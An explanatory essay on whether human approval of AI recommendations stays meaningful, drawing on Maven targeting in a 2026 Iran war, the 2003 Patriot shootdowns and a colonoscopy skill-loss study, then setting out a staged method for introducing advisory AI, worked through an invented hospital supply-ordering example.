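Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let them make a thousand good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. A single reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. The 18th Airborne's targeting cell has 20 people. If they divided the work, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, but all 20 would need the authority to approve targets. If one commander also had to review every target, that commander would still have only 3.6 seconds for each.

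An analyst can probably confirm in 72 seconds that the object in a picture is a tank, but finding out who uses a building takes longer. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 20 people can do 120 checks an hour, and a thousand checks an hour would require 167 people. The Army would then lose much of the staff savings that made Maven famous.

Mistakes also become harder to notice as they become rarer. At a thousand recommendations an hour, each of the 20 reviewers sees 50. If 1% are wrong, a reviewer sees a wrong one every two hours. If the AI improves and only 0.1% are wrong, it still makes 24 mistakes a day, but each reviewer sees one only every 20 hours. A reviewer may then work two full shifts without a good reason to refuse anything.

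### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Approval can fail even when there is only one decision to make. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies them, partly by how they fly. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a launch, which a person has to approve. In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew intervenes, because they may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile.

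On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be heading for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery had loaded only one of the two kinds of code the query could use. Its own communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

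The inquiry criticised the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile as too broad, because they covered many types that Iraq might not have. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The crew could not have known that, and waiting would have been a poor choice if the missile had been real.

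Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who used to work on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, explains that staff at a headquarters saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready, so the people involved had approved the launch without realising it.

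The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had faced nine missile attacks while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. The board judged that Patriot had done well against missiles, but it wanted operators to have more control and called for changes to the software, displays and training.

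John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot in its early years and returned to study the accidents. He found that crews had practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system, but they needed enough expertise to recognise when the software was wrong. He also thought it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long, uneventful shifts just because they were told to. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A crew that can't judge a recommendation will approve it, so the difference between semi-automatic and automatic mode matters less than it appears to.

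Better training would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado another source of information, though. A very experienced crew might have noticed that the track looked odd for a missile, but they would still have had one minute to decide and no reply to their query.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the first day's total was reportedly ten times what the military could process before Maven. Senior officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

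In May, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the Pentagon's systems had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". Stanley also wrote that synchronising targeting in the region takes hours instead of weeks. The two figures may describe different steps, but Stanley defines neither, and neither measures how long a person spent looking at a target.

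A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, far fewer than the thousand an hour that Army leaders hope for. Twenty reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent almost 29 minutes on each. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, which would have left even more time for review. So we can't conclude from the pace of the strikes that approval was a formality. To judge that, we would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, what they could see, and how often they rejected a target.

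Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), said that humans keep the final authority over targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). Stanley says the tools "amplify human judgment". Nobody has produced good evidence that Maven launched attacks by itself, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final authority over whether to fire.

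Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather its rate fell below 30%. Errors this frequent give analysts a reason to keep checking the AI's output. Both the software and its uses have changed since then, so we can't use these figures to estimate its error rate in the war.

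### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). CNN reported at least 156 deaths (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*), and Iranian state media put the total at 182.

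The United States opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In May, Cooper said the investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. But in July, AP (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

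The most detailed official finding comes from the UN mission that the Human Rights Council set up in 2022. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators said US forces had acted recklessly. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), they also concluded that the school building itself was the target, and that it wasn't hit accidentally by a missile meant for the neighbouring military site. The attackers could still have targeted the building without knowing it was a school, if they believed that the military still used it.

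Sources told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the military relied on outdated intelligence when it struck the Iranian school and believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only outdated information and didn't compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

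AI's part is much less certain. Soon after the strike, Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who said over-reliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary of that account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, leaves out the other causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

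These accounts can all be true. Maven may have recommended the site because somebody had left an old record in a database, and a person may have approved it after consulting the same record. But the claims about Maven are still allegations, because they rest on anonymous descriptions of a document that the Pentagon had not published. If they are right, a reviewer who relied on the old record might have approved the strike just as readily with ten minutes to decide as with ten seconds.

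Someone whose job was to look for civilians might have checked another source. Senator Mark Kelly's office reports in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff* that he told Cooper CENTCOM appeared to have cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. In a letter to the defence secretary, Crow and Warren (2026) cite the Pentagon's inspector general, who found in May that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties in this area. The Intercept (2026) reports that the military meanwhile made greater use of AI, both to choose targets and to limit civilian harm. A larger team would have had more time to look, though none of this shows that it would have caught the error at Minab.

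### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that holds hearings but doesn't write laws, heard testimony on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* were two people from human rights organisations, two from policy institutes and an academic. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing is better evidence of what critics fear than of how officers reviewed targets in Iran.

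One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, has a different criticism. He told O'Connor that the military uses targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. An officer could carefully review each of 13,000 targets without asking whether hitting them would end the war, because no single recommendation includes that question.

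The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would close a gap, because the present directive concentrates on weapons, and software that only recommends targets can do as much damage if people approve whatever it recommends.

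### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, calls an operator in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

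The *John S. McCain* collision is a partial example. The chief petty officer who trained the crew pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and lost a rank, although he had received at most an hour of instruction himself and the NTSB mainly blamed the Navy's oversight.

Operators in a crumple zone are sometimes at fault themselves. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The NTSB blamed the driver's inattention but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to keep them alert. The driver's job was to watch a car that nearly always drove itself, which is the kind of work Hawley said people do badly.

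Blaming the software can be just as unfair, since it lets commanders and managers escape responsibility. If investigators find that Maven recommended the school at Minab, they should still ask who left the old record in place and who decided how many people would check it. The officer who approved the strike deserves much more blame if the reviewers had easy access to a recent image than if nobody had given them one. The officer's blame also depends on whether they could refuse a target without harming their career.

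### Do operators lose the skill to disagree?

An operator who rarely works without the AI may eventually be unable to tell when it is wrong. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, conducted at four Polish colonoscopy centres. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the centres had introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

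The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. It is disturbing because it appeared so soon and in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than a loss of skill may explain the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly assign some doctors to work without ever using the AI. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first period. An AI that helps doctors should have raised that rate unless the patients or the working conditions had also changed. Or perhaps the doctors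 were searching less carefully in every colonoscopy, and the AI only partly made up for it.

Research on pilots suggests that mental skills are more at risk than manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A battle manager's work consists mostly of such tasks, so an advisory AI could weaken the skills operators need to check it. The sample was small, though, and nobody seems to have measured skill loss in battle managers who use AI.

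### Can an organisation keep approval meaningful?

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of recommendations. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a cell of 20 people should receive no more than 120 an hour. Commanders will be tempted to raise the limit when a battle is going badly, and they may sometimes be right, because a missile launcher that is not struck can also kill people.

A cell could instead sort its cases into clear and doubtful ones and spend more time on the doubtful ones. With a thousand recommendations an hour, 20 people who spent ten seconds on each of 900 clear cases would have ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This uses attention efficiently if someone can tell which cases are doubtful. At Minab, a record that wrongly listed the school as part of a naval base might have put it among the clear cases.

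Time set aside for review helps only if reviewers use it. If an approval button stays locked for two minutes, a tired officer can wait without checking anything. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) calls for a person to verify every lethal action, with reports afterwards and independent boards to investigate failures. The boards could be valuable, but an officer can satisfy the verification rule by signing without checking. It would be better to make reviewers record something they can learn only by checking, such as the date of the latest satellite image and what it shows at the entrance.

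*Independent checks* address the apparent failure at Minab more directly. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of bad targets. Two reviewers together catch 84% if their mistakes are unrelated, but if both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch nothing the first missed. A useful second check therefore needs a different source of information as well as a different person.

Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to examine, according to The Decoder. This looks like little extra work. If the software had flagged 2% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, and each flag had taken half an hour to resolve, the work would have taken 130 hours, or about three weeks for one person. Public maps are sometimes wrong, and an enemy could label a weapons store as a school, so a conflict should prompt a closer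 look but not decide the matter by itself.

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. More AI could be a sensible response to a mistake that involved AI, since software can compare images without fatigue. But if the checking software uses the same database as the program that proposed the target, both will make the same errors, and reviewers will feel more confident than before.

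Practising without the AI is the obvious defence against skill loss, although the Polish study didn't test it. A hospital could have doctors do some colonoscopies unaided and track how many adenomas they find, but patients on those days would lose whatever help the AI gives. Armed forces can avoid this problem because crews already train in simulators. Crews could plan some simulated battles without the AI and others with an AI set to make mistakes, including a few based on old records.

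Such exercises would also test whether crews still catch the AI's mistakes before approving its advice. If they reject 18 of 20 planted mistakes at the speed they expect in war, their approval is a safeguard. If they reject only two, the commander should treat the system as an acting AI, even if the manual calls it advisory, and either slow it down or restrict what it may recommend.

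## How can an advisory AI be introduced, and when should it be allowed to act?

A team can run exercises with planted mistakes before an AI advises anyone in live work. These exercises are part of a longer procedure in which the AI gains more influence over real decisions only after the team has measured how it performs with less. The six stages below combine practices from hospitals, laboratories and armed forces. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence against a faster or slower one, so the order is a matter of judgement.

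| Stage | What the team records | Go on if | Go back if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a task | How often people do it, how long it takes, what mistakes cost | It is frequent and burdensome, and people can undo mistakes | No suitable task exists; leave the work as it is | Judgement |
| 2. Watch the work without AI | Errors, time and workload | Operators agree on what counts as an error | They can't agree; choose another task | Mostly judgement |
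| 3. Silent running | The AI's hidden advice, the operator's decision and the outcome | The AI is often right where operators are wrong, and makes no serious errors | Its mistakes come from something the engineers didn't know about the work | Evidence that accuracy varies between sites |
| 4. Advice in exercises | Right advice rejected, wrong advice accepted | Operators catch most planted errors and keep most good advice | They miss too many | Experiments support the measures; the pass marks are judgement |
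| 5. Advice in live work | The same, plus outcomes with and without advice | Outcomes improve at an acceptable cost in time | A serious error occurs, or outcomes get worse | Randomised trials show that such tests are practical |
| 6. Wider use | The same, for each site and software version | Each new site repeats a short silent run | The software or the conditions change | Evidence that sites differ; the rest is judgement |

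### Choosing the task and measuring the work

Suppose a hospital wants help ordering everyday supplies. All the figures for this hospital are invented. The operators are four stores clerks, who place about 100 orders a day for 20 wards. Nobody enjoys the task, and it is frequent, so evidence builds up quickly. Most mistakes are easy to fix, because spare gloves can go back to the store and a porter can fetch a missing box. The clerks list the items a ward can't do without for even an hour, such as drip lines. The team calls any order that would leave a ward without one of these a *serious error*.

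For 50 working days the engineers sit in the stores office while the clerks work as usual. The team counts an order as wrong if the ward runs short before the next delivery or ends up with more than a month's surplus. By that definition 300 of 5,000 orders are wrong, or 6%, and an order takes four minutes on average. The clerks also fill in a short workload questionnaire at the end of each shift. (A common one is NASA's Task Load Index, which asks people to rate such things as mental effort, time pressure and frustration.)

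Two clerks then separately judge the same 100 past orders and disagree about four. If they had disagreed about 25, any later error rate would mean little, and the team would need a clearer definition or a different task.

The Army's comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is hard to interpret because nobody measured the old way of working.

### Silent running

The AI now recommends a quantity for every order, but the clerks can't see it. The engineers save each recommendation before the clerk orders, so it can't be based on the clerk's work. Epic's sepsis model looked better than it was partly because it used antibiotic orders that doctors had already placed.

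An AI's advice on supplies is unusually easy to score, because a week later anyone can see how many gloves a ward used, whether or not a clerk would have followed the advice. If the ward ran out, it needed more gloves than it used, so a clerk has to ask the nurses how many. A sepsis alert hidden from doctors is much harder to score, since they may treat the patient before anyone can tell whether the alert was right.

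In the first run the AI gets 8% of orders wrong, more than the clerks do. Most of the extra mistakes involve surgical wards. The theatre manager emails the clerks when the operating timetable changes, and the engineers had not thought to ask about these emails. The project goes back a stage, and the engineers spend two more weeks noting everything that reaches the clerks by phone and email. They then add the timetable to the AI's data and run it silently again. They use new orders, because a program corrected using last month's mistakes would do well on last month's orders anyway.

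The second run covers 3,000 orders in 30 working days.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2,730 | 150 |
| AI wrong | 90 | 30 |

The AI is now wrong 120 times (4%) and the clerks 180 times (6%). Clerks who accepted every recommendation would make 120 mistakes. If they always chose correctly between the AI's answer and their own, they would make only 30, and if they always chose wrongly, 270. The team can calculate this range from silent running but can't tell where in it the clerks will end up, because silent running doesn't test how they use the AI's recommendations.

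The evidence for testing on site is good. Hospitals needed very different thresholds for the second version of Epic's model, and none could have learned its own from another hospital's results. The length of the silent run should depend mainly on how rare the team's most worrying errors are.

### What a clean record proves

The AI made no serious errors in 3,000 orders. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

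(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the exact numerator is the natural logarithm of 20, or 2.996). If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so statisticians call 3/*n* the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Cases with no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Working days needed at 100 orders a day | What the bound would still allow |
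|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 3 | One serious error a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 30 | One every 10 days |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 300 | One every 100 days |

Three hundred cases without a serious error support only the claim that the serious error rate is below about 1%. One serious error in 300 cases would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and representative, and orders are often neither. A delivery strike, for example, may cause the AI to get a whole day's orders wrong. The 3,000 orders are then more like 30 separate tests, one for each day, and serious errors could still occur on as many as one day in ten. And if the silent run took place in summer, it provides no evidence about how the AI would handle a winter flu outbreak. A team can partly address this by including old data from bad weeks, provided someone remembers which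 weeks those were.

### Exercises with planted errors

The clerks now see the AI's advice for the first time, in an exercise. Each works through 100 past orders for which the team knows the right quantity. The engineers have planted errors in 40 of the 400 recommendations, without marking them, and the other 360 are correct. Some of these *seeded* errors are crude, such as an extra zero. Others copy mistakes from the silent run, including a quantity that would have been right before the operating timetable changed.

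The clerks accept 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations (70%) and reject 18 of the 360 right ones (5%). The team had agreed beforehand that the clerks must accept no more than a third of the wrong ones, so the system fails. The engineers then show the ward's recent use and its timetable next to each recommendation, and the clerks review the errors they missed. In a second exercise with different errors, the clerks accept 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations (30%) and reject 22 of the 360 right ones (6%).

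With only 40 planted errors, the true figure could be between about 18% and 45%, so a team should repeat the exercise and pool the results. The clerks may also have done better than they would at work, because one recommendation in ten was wrong and they knew they were being tested. A few long sessions with only one or two errors would be more realistic but more tedious.

Managers often report the share of advice that operators accept, perhaps because software can count it without help. It went *down* between the two exercises, from 92.5% to 87.5%, while the clerks' checking improved. Two clerks with the same acceptance rate can also be completely different:

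| | Right advice accepted (of 360) | Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 360 | 0 | 90% |
| Clerk who doesn't read the advice | 324 | 36 | 90% |

The second clerk accepts nine recommendations in ten, regardless of what they are. A high acceptance rate may mean that the AI is good, that the clerk is careless or that rejecting advice is a nuisance. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many of the accepted recommendations were wrong.

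### Advice in live work

The team next picks ten of the 20 wards at random and shows the clerks advice for those wards only. The same clerks order for both groups, so differences in skill between clerks can't explain the result. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation takes one click. Explaining a rejection is optional, because busy clerks would learn to agree if only rejections needed a written reason. The engineers ask about interesting cases informally.

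If the clerks handle 3,000 recommendations as they did in the second exercise, they should make about 66 mistakes (2.2%). After 60 working days, they have made 90 (3%) on the wards with advice and 183 (6.1%) on the others. Advice has roughly halved the errors, but the rate is still higher than predicted. Either the clerks are checking less well in real work than they did in the exercise, or the AI is making mistakes that are harder to spot.

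An order takes 2.5 minutes with advice instead of four, but the team should read this figure together with the others. If the time later fell to 20 seconds, the clerks might have become very efficient or might have stopped checking, and another exercise with planted errors would show which had happened. Workload also doesn't always fall with time. A clerk may finish sooner but feel more tired, because the easy orders that used to provide a rest now take almost no time.

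If a serious error reaches a ward, the hospital returns to silent running, with the advice hidden, until the engineers understand what happened. The team wrote this rule down beforehand so that nobody has to argue about it on the day.

When the hospital extends the assistant to all 20 wards, it names the person who will maintain the system and has the clerks order by hand one day a month. It then offers the assistant to a nearby children's hospital, which starts with its own silent run and soon finds that the AI is ordering adult-sized masks.

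### When the record no longer applies

The results apply only to one version of the software, used by particular people on particular work. Suppose the supplier replaces the model in the tenth month. The engineers run the new version on the 3,000 orders from the silent run, which they have kept from the supplier so that nobody could train a model on them. The new version makes 105 mistakes instead of 120, but 35 of the 105 are in orders that the old version got right, and the clerks have never seen mistakes like these. They have learned to double-check surgical-ward orders, and the new mistakes may be elsewhere. The team can therefore perform worse for a while even though the AI has improved. The hospital should plant the new kinds of error in another exercise before it switches versions.

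Replaying old cases is quick, but it only tests conditions that have already occurred. For example, if a glove manufacturer starts packing 50 gloves in a box instead of 100, every order could deliver half as many gloves even though the software hasn't changed.

The hospital in the example needs most of a year to get from the baseline to wider use, and a supplier may release several new models in that time. A hospital can ask for a contract that lets it keep an old version until it has tested the new one. However, it may then miss improvements, and security faults will sometimes force it to update anyway.

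### What aviation and defence rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied similar ideas to much more dangerous work in guidance published in 2024, which divides AI into three levels. At level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by helping a pilot choose between options. At level 2 it works with the person as a team and may carry out some decisions under that person's oversight. At level 3 it decides and acts largely by itself. The guidance covers the first two levels, and its requirements are stricter at the higher level and where a failure could do more harm. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. The levels classify uses of AI, and a product doesn't have to start at level 1 and move up.

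The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules for AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), require more senior approval for riskier uses. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the standard in version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight". A 2024 UK government concept note, which sets no rules, lists seven kinds of factor that affect how much of a decision to give a machine: the situation, time, information, technology, law, risk and trust. It also calls for continuous testing, because models trained on hypothetical scenarios may behave unpredictably in a volatile environment.

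The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" by itself. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. At the second review, the officials check that the weapon has been tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures. They also check that operators can switch its functions on and off by clear procedures and that somebody will monitor changes in its data and surroundings. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

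The directive requires new reviews of the weapon if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved. Smaller changes still require tests to make sure that critical safety features work as well as before. The hospital should treat an old record in much the same way.

Its standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A commander can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it select targets by itself.

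Many weapons are also exempt from the reviews. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if they fire only at equipment and an operator supervises them. *Semi-autonomous* weapons, which may find and rank targets but engage only those an operator has selected, are exempt too. This second exemption assumes that the operator really chooses the targets. If a crew approves whatever the software ranks highest, the weapon is in practice autonomous but still exempt. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse the names of these categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy the weapons.

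The directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an Army depot's ordering assistant. There is disagreement about whether it should cover software that proposes targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that it should, because software that chooses what to strike and directs a weapon there can select and engage targets in the directive's sense. A Hudson Institute analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the House's plan to include mission planning as well would be a "big change".

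The January 2023 text of the directive may be replaced. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes separate proposals in Congress. Anyone planning a project around the reviews should check which text is in force.

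Rules also need people to apply them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from a GAO review that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The terms "appropriate oversight" and "appropriate judgment" also don't specify how many wrong recommendations a unit's operators may accept, so the unit has to set that number itself and test for it.

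### When may the AI act?

After a year of advice from the AI, the clerks are bored with approving glove orders. The earlier formula can help the hospital decide whether to keep requiring their approval. A check is worthwhile if it takes less time than the harm it prevents on average, *e* × (1 − *w*) × *C*, measured in minutes. The AI is wrong in 4% of orders (*e*), and the clerks accept 30% of its mistakes (*w*). If a wrong glove order wastes 20 minutes of somebody's time (*C*), a check prevents 0.04 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.56 minutes of harm but takes 2.5 minutes, so the hospital would do better to let the AI order gloves without approval. If a missing drip line does as much harm as 600 lost minutes, the same check prevents 16.8 minutes of harm, and the clerks should go on approving drip lines.

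The sum is necessary but not sufficient. The hospital should also be able to answer yes to these questions, which are mostly a matter of judgement:

1. Is the task narrow, and does something other than the AI enforce the limits? The ordering system could refuse any order below half or above twice the usual amount. Orders of slightly more than half would still pass every week while the shelves emptied, so the hospital also needs an alarm for low stock.
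2. Would somebody notice a mistake in time to undo it?
3. Is the record long enough for the error rate that the hospital can tolerate, and does it come from this version in these conditions?
4. Does a named person answer for the AI's orders, with the time and authority to stop it?
5. Can the clerks still do the job without it?

The hospital can make this step gradual too. For the first month, the AI's glove orders wait two hours before they go out, and a clerk can cancel them. After that, a clerk checks two of each day's 40 orders, chosen at random. From these checks the engineers can learn some of what they used to learn from rejected advice, but slowly, because collecting 300 checked orders would take 150 working days. After an ordinary software update, the AI goes back to only giving advice until the engineers have tested the new version.

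At US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, people watch AI agents do routine tasks, and a board decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that all the work still had a human in the loop. He also said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. Deciding task by task is sensible, but Eubank gave no error rates and no standard that an agent has to meet. Saving that much time will put the board under pressure to approve unsupervised work.

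An organisation might prefer to adjust the AI's authority continuously. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a planner and an AI judging whether a cyberattack on an air-defence network would do too much harm to civilians. In their model, the AI's authority changes at the rate

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty,

with each quantity starting between 0 and 1. At the starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the last two terms cancel out, and authority rises because of trust alone. It climbed cautiously for half an hour and then fell sharply when trust collapsed. Maathuis and Cools chose the inputs for illustration, so the result is not evidence about real crews. Their idea that authority should go down as readily as up is a good one. Trust is a risky thing to base it on, though, since the clerks who missed 28 of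 40 planted errors presumably trusted the AI quite a lot. Measured errors would be a safer input.

### Should some tasks stay advisory for good?

For some tasks, no organisation will ever collect a long enough record. To show that an AI fires at the wrong target less than once in 100,000 decisions, testers would need about 300,000 independent, representative cases without a mistake. Simulators can generate that many cases, but testers can't be sure that the simulations resemble the next war, and an enemy who studies the AI will try to create conditions that differ from them.

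People may also be better at handling events that no designer foresaw. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. The study included only successes, so it can't show how often pilots fail in such conditions or whether an AI would do worse. But it shows that a system can depend on improvisation that isn't in its written procedures.

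In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from his experience leading a platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised his men to fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI that compared the sensors and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a machine should never make such a decision in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomy may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler.

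The story supports advisory AI better than it supports human judgement, which failed despite having every advantage Ramos could ask for. He also claims that no amount of data or computing power can give AI the necessary judgement. That is a bold prediction, given how many earlier predictions about AI have proved wrong. CSIS also points out that indefinite caution carries risks, because Russia already uses autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. It wants American forces to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises, which they can do while still requiring a person's approval in combat until the results are known.

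A better reason to keep some decisions with people is accountability, which would still matter if an AI's forecasts were perfect. If a shortage leaves the hospital with drip lines for only three of the four wards that need them, the AI can forecast how long each ward could wait. But choosing which ward goes without means deciding whose patients bear the risk, and those patients' families are entitled to an explanation from a person who made the choice and can be held to account for it.
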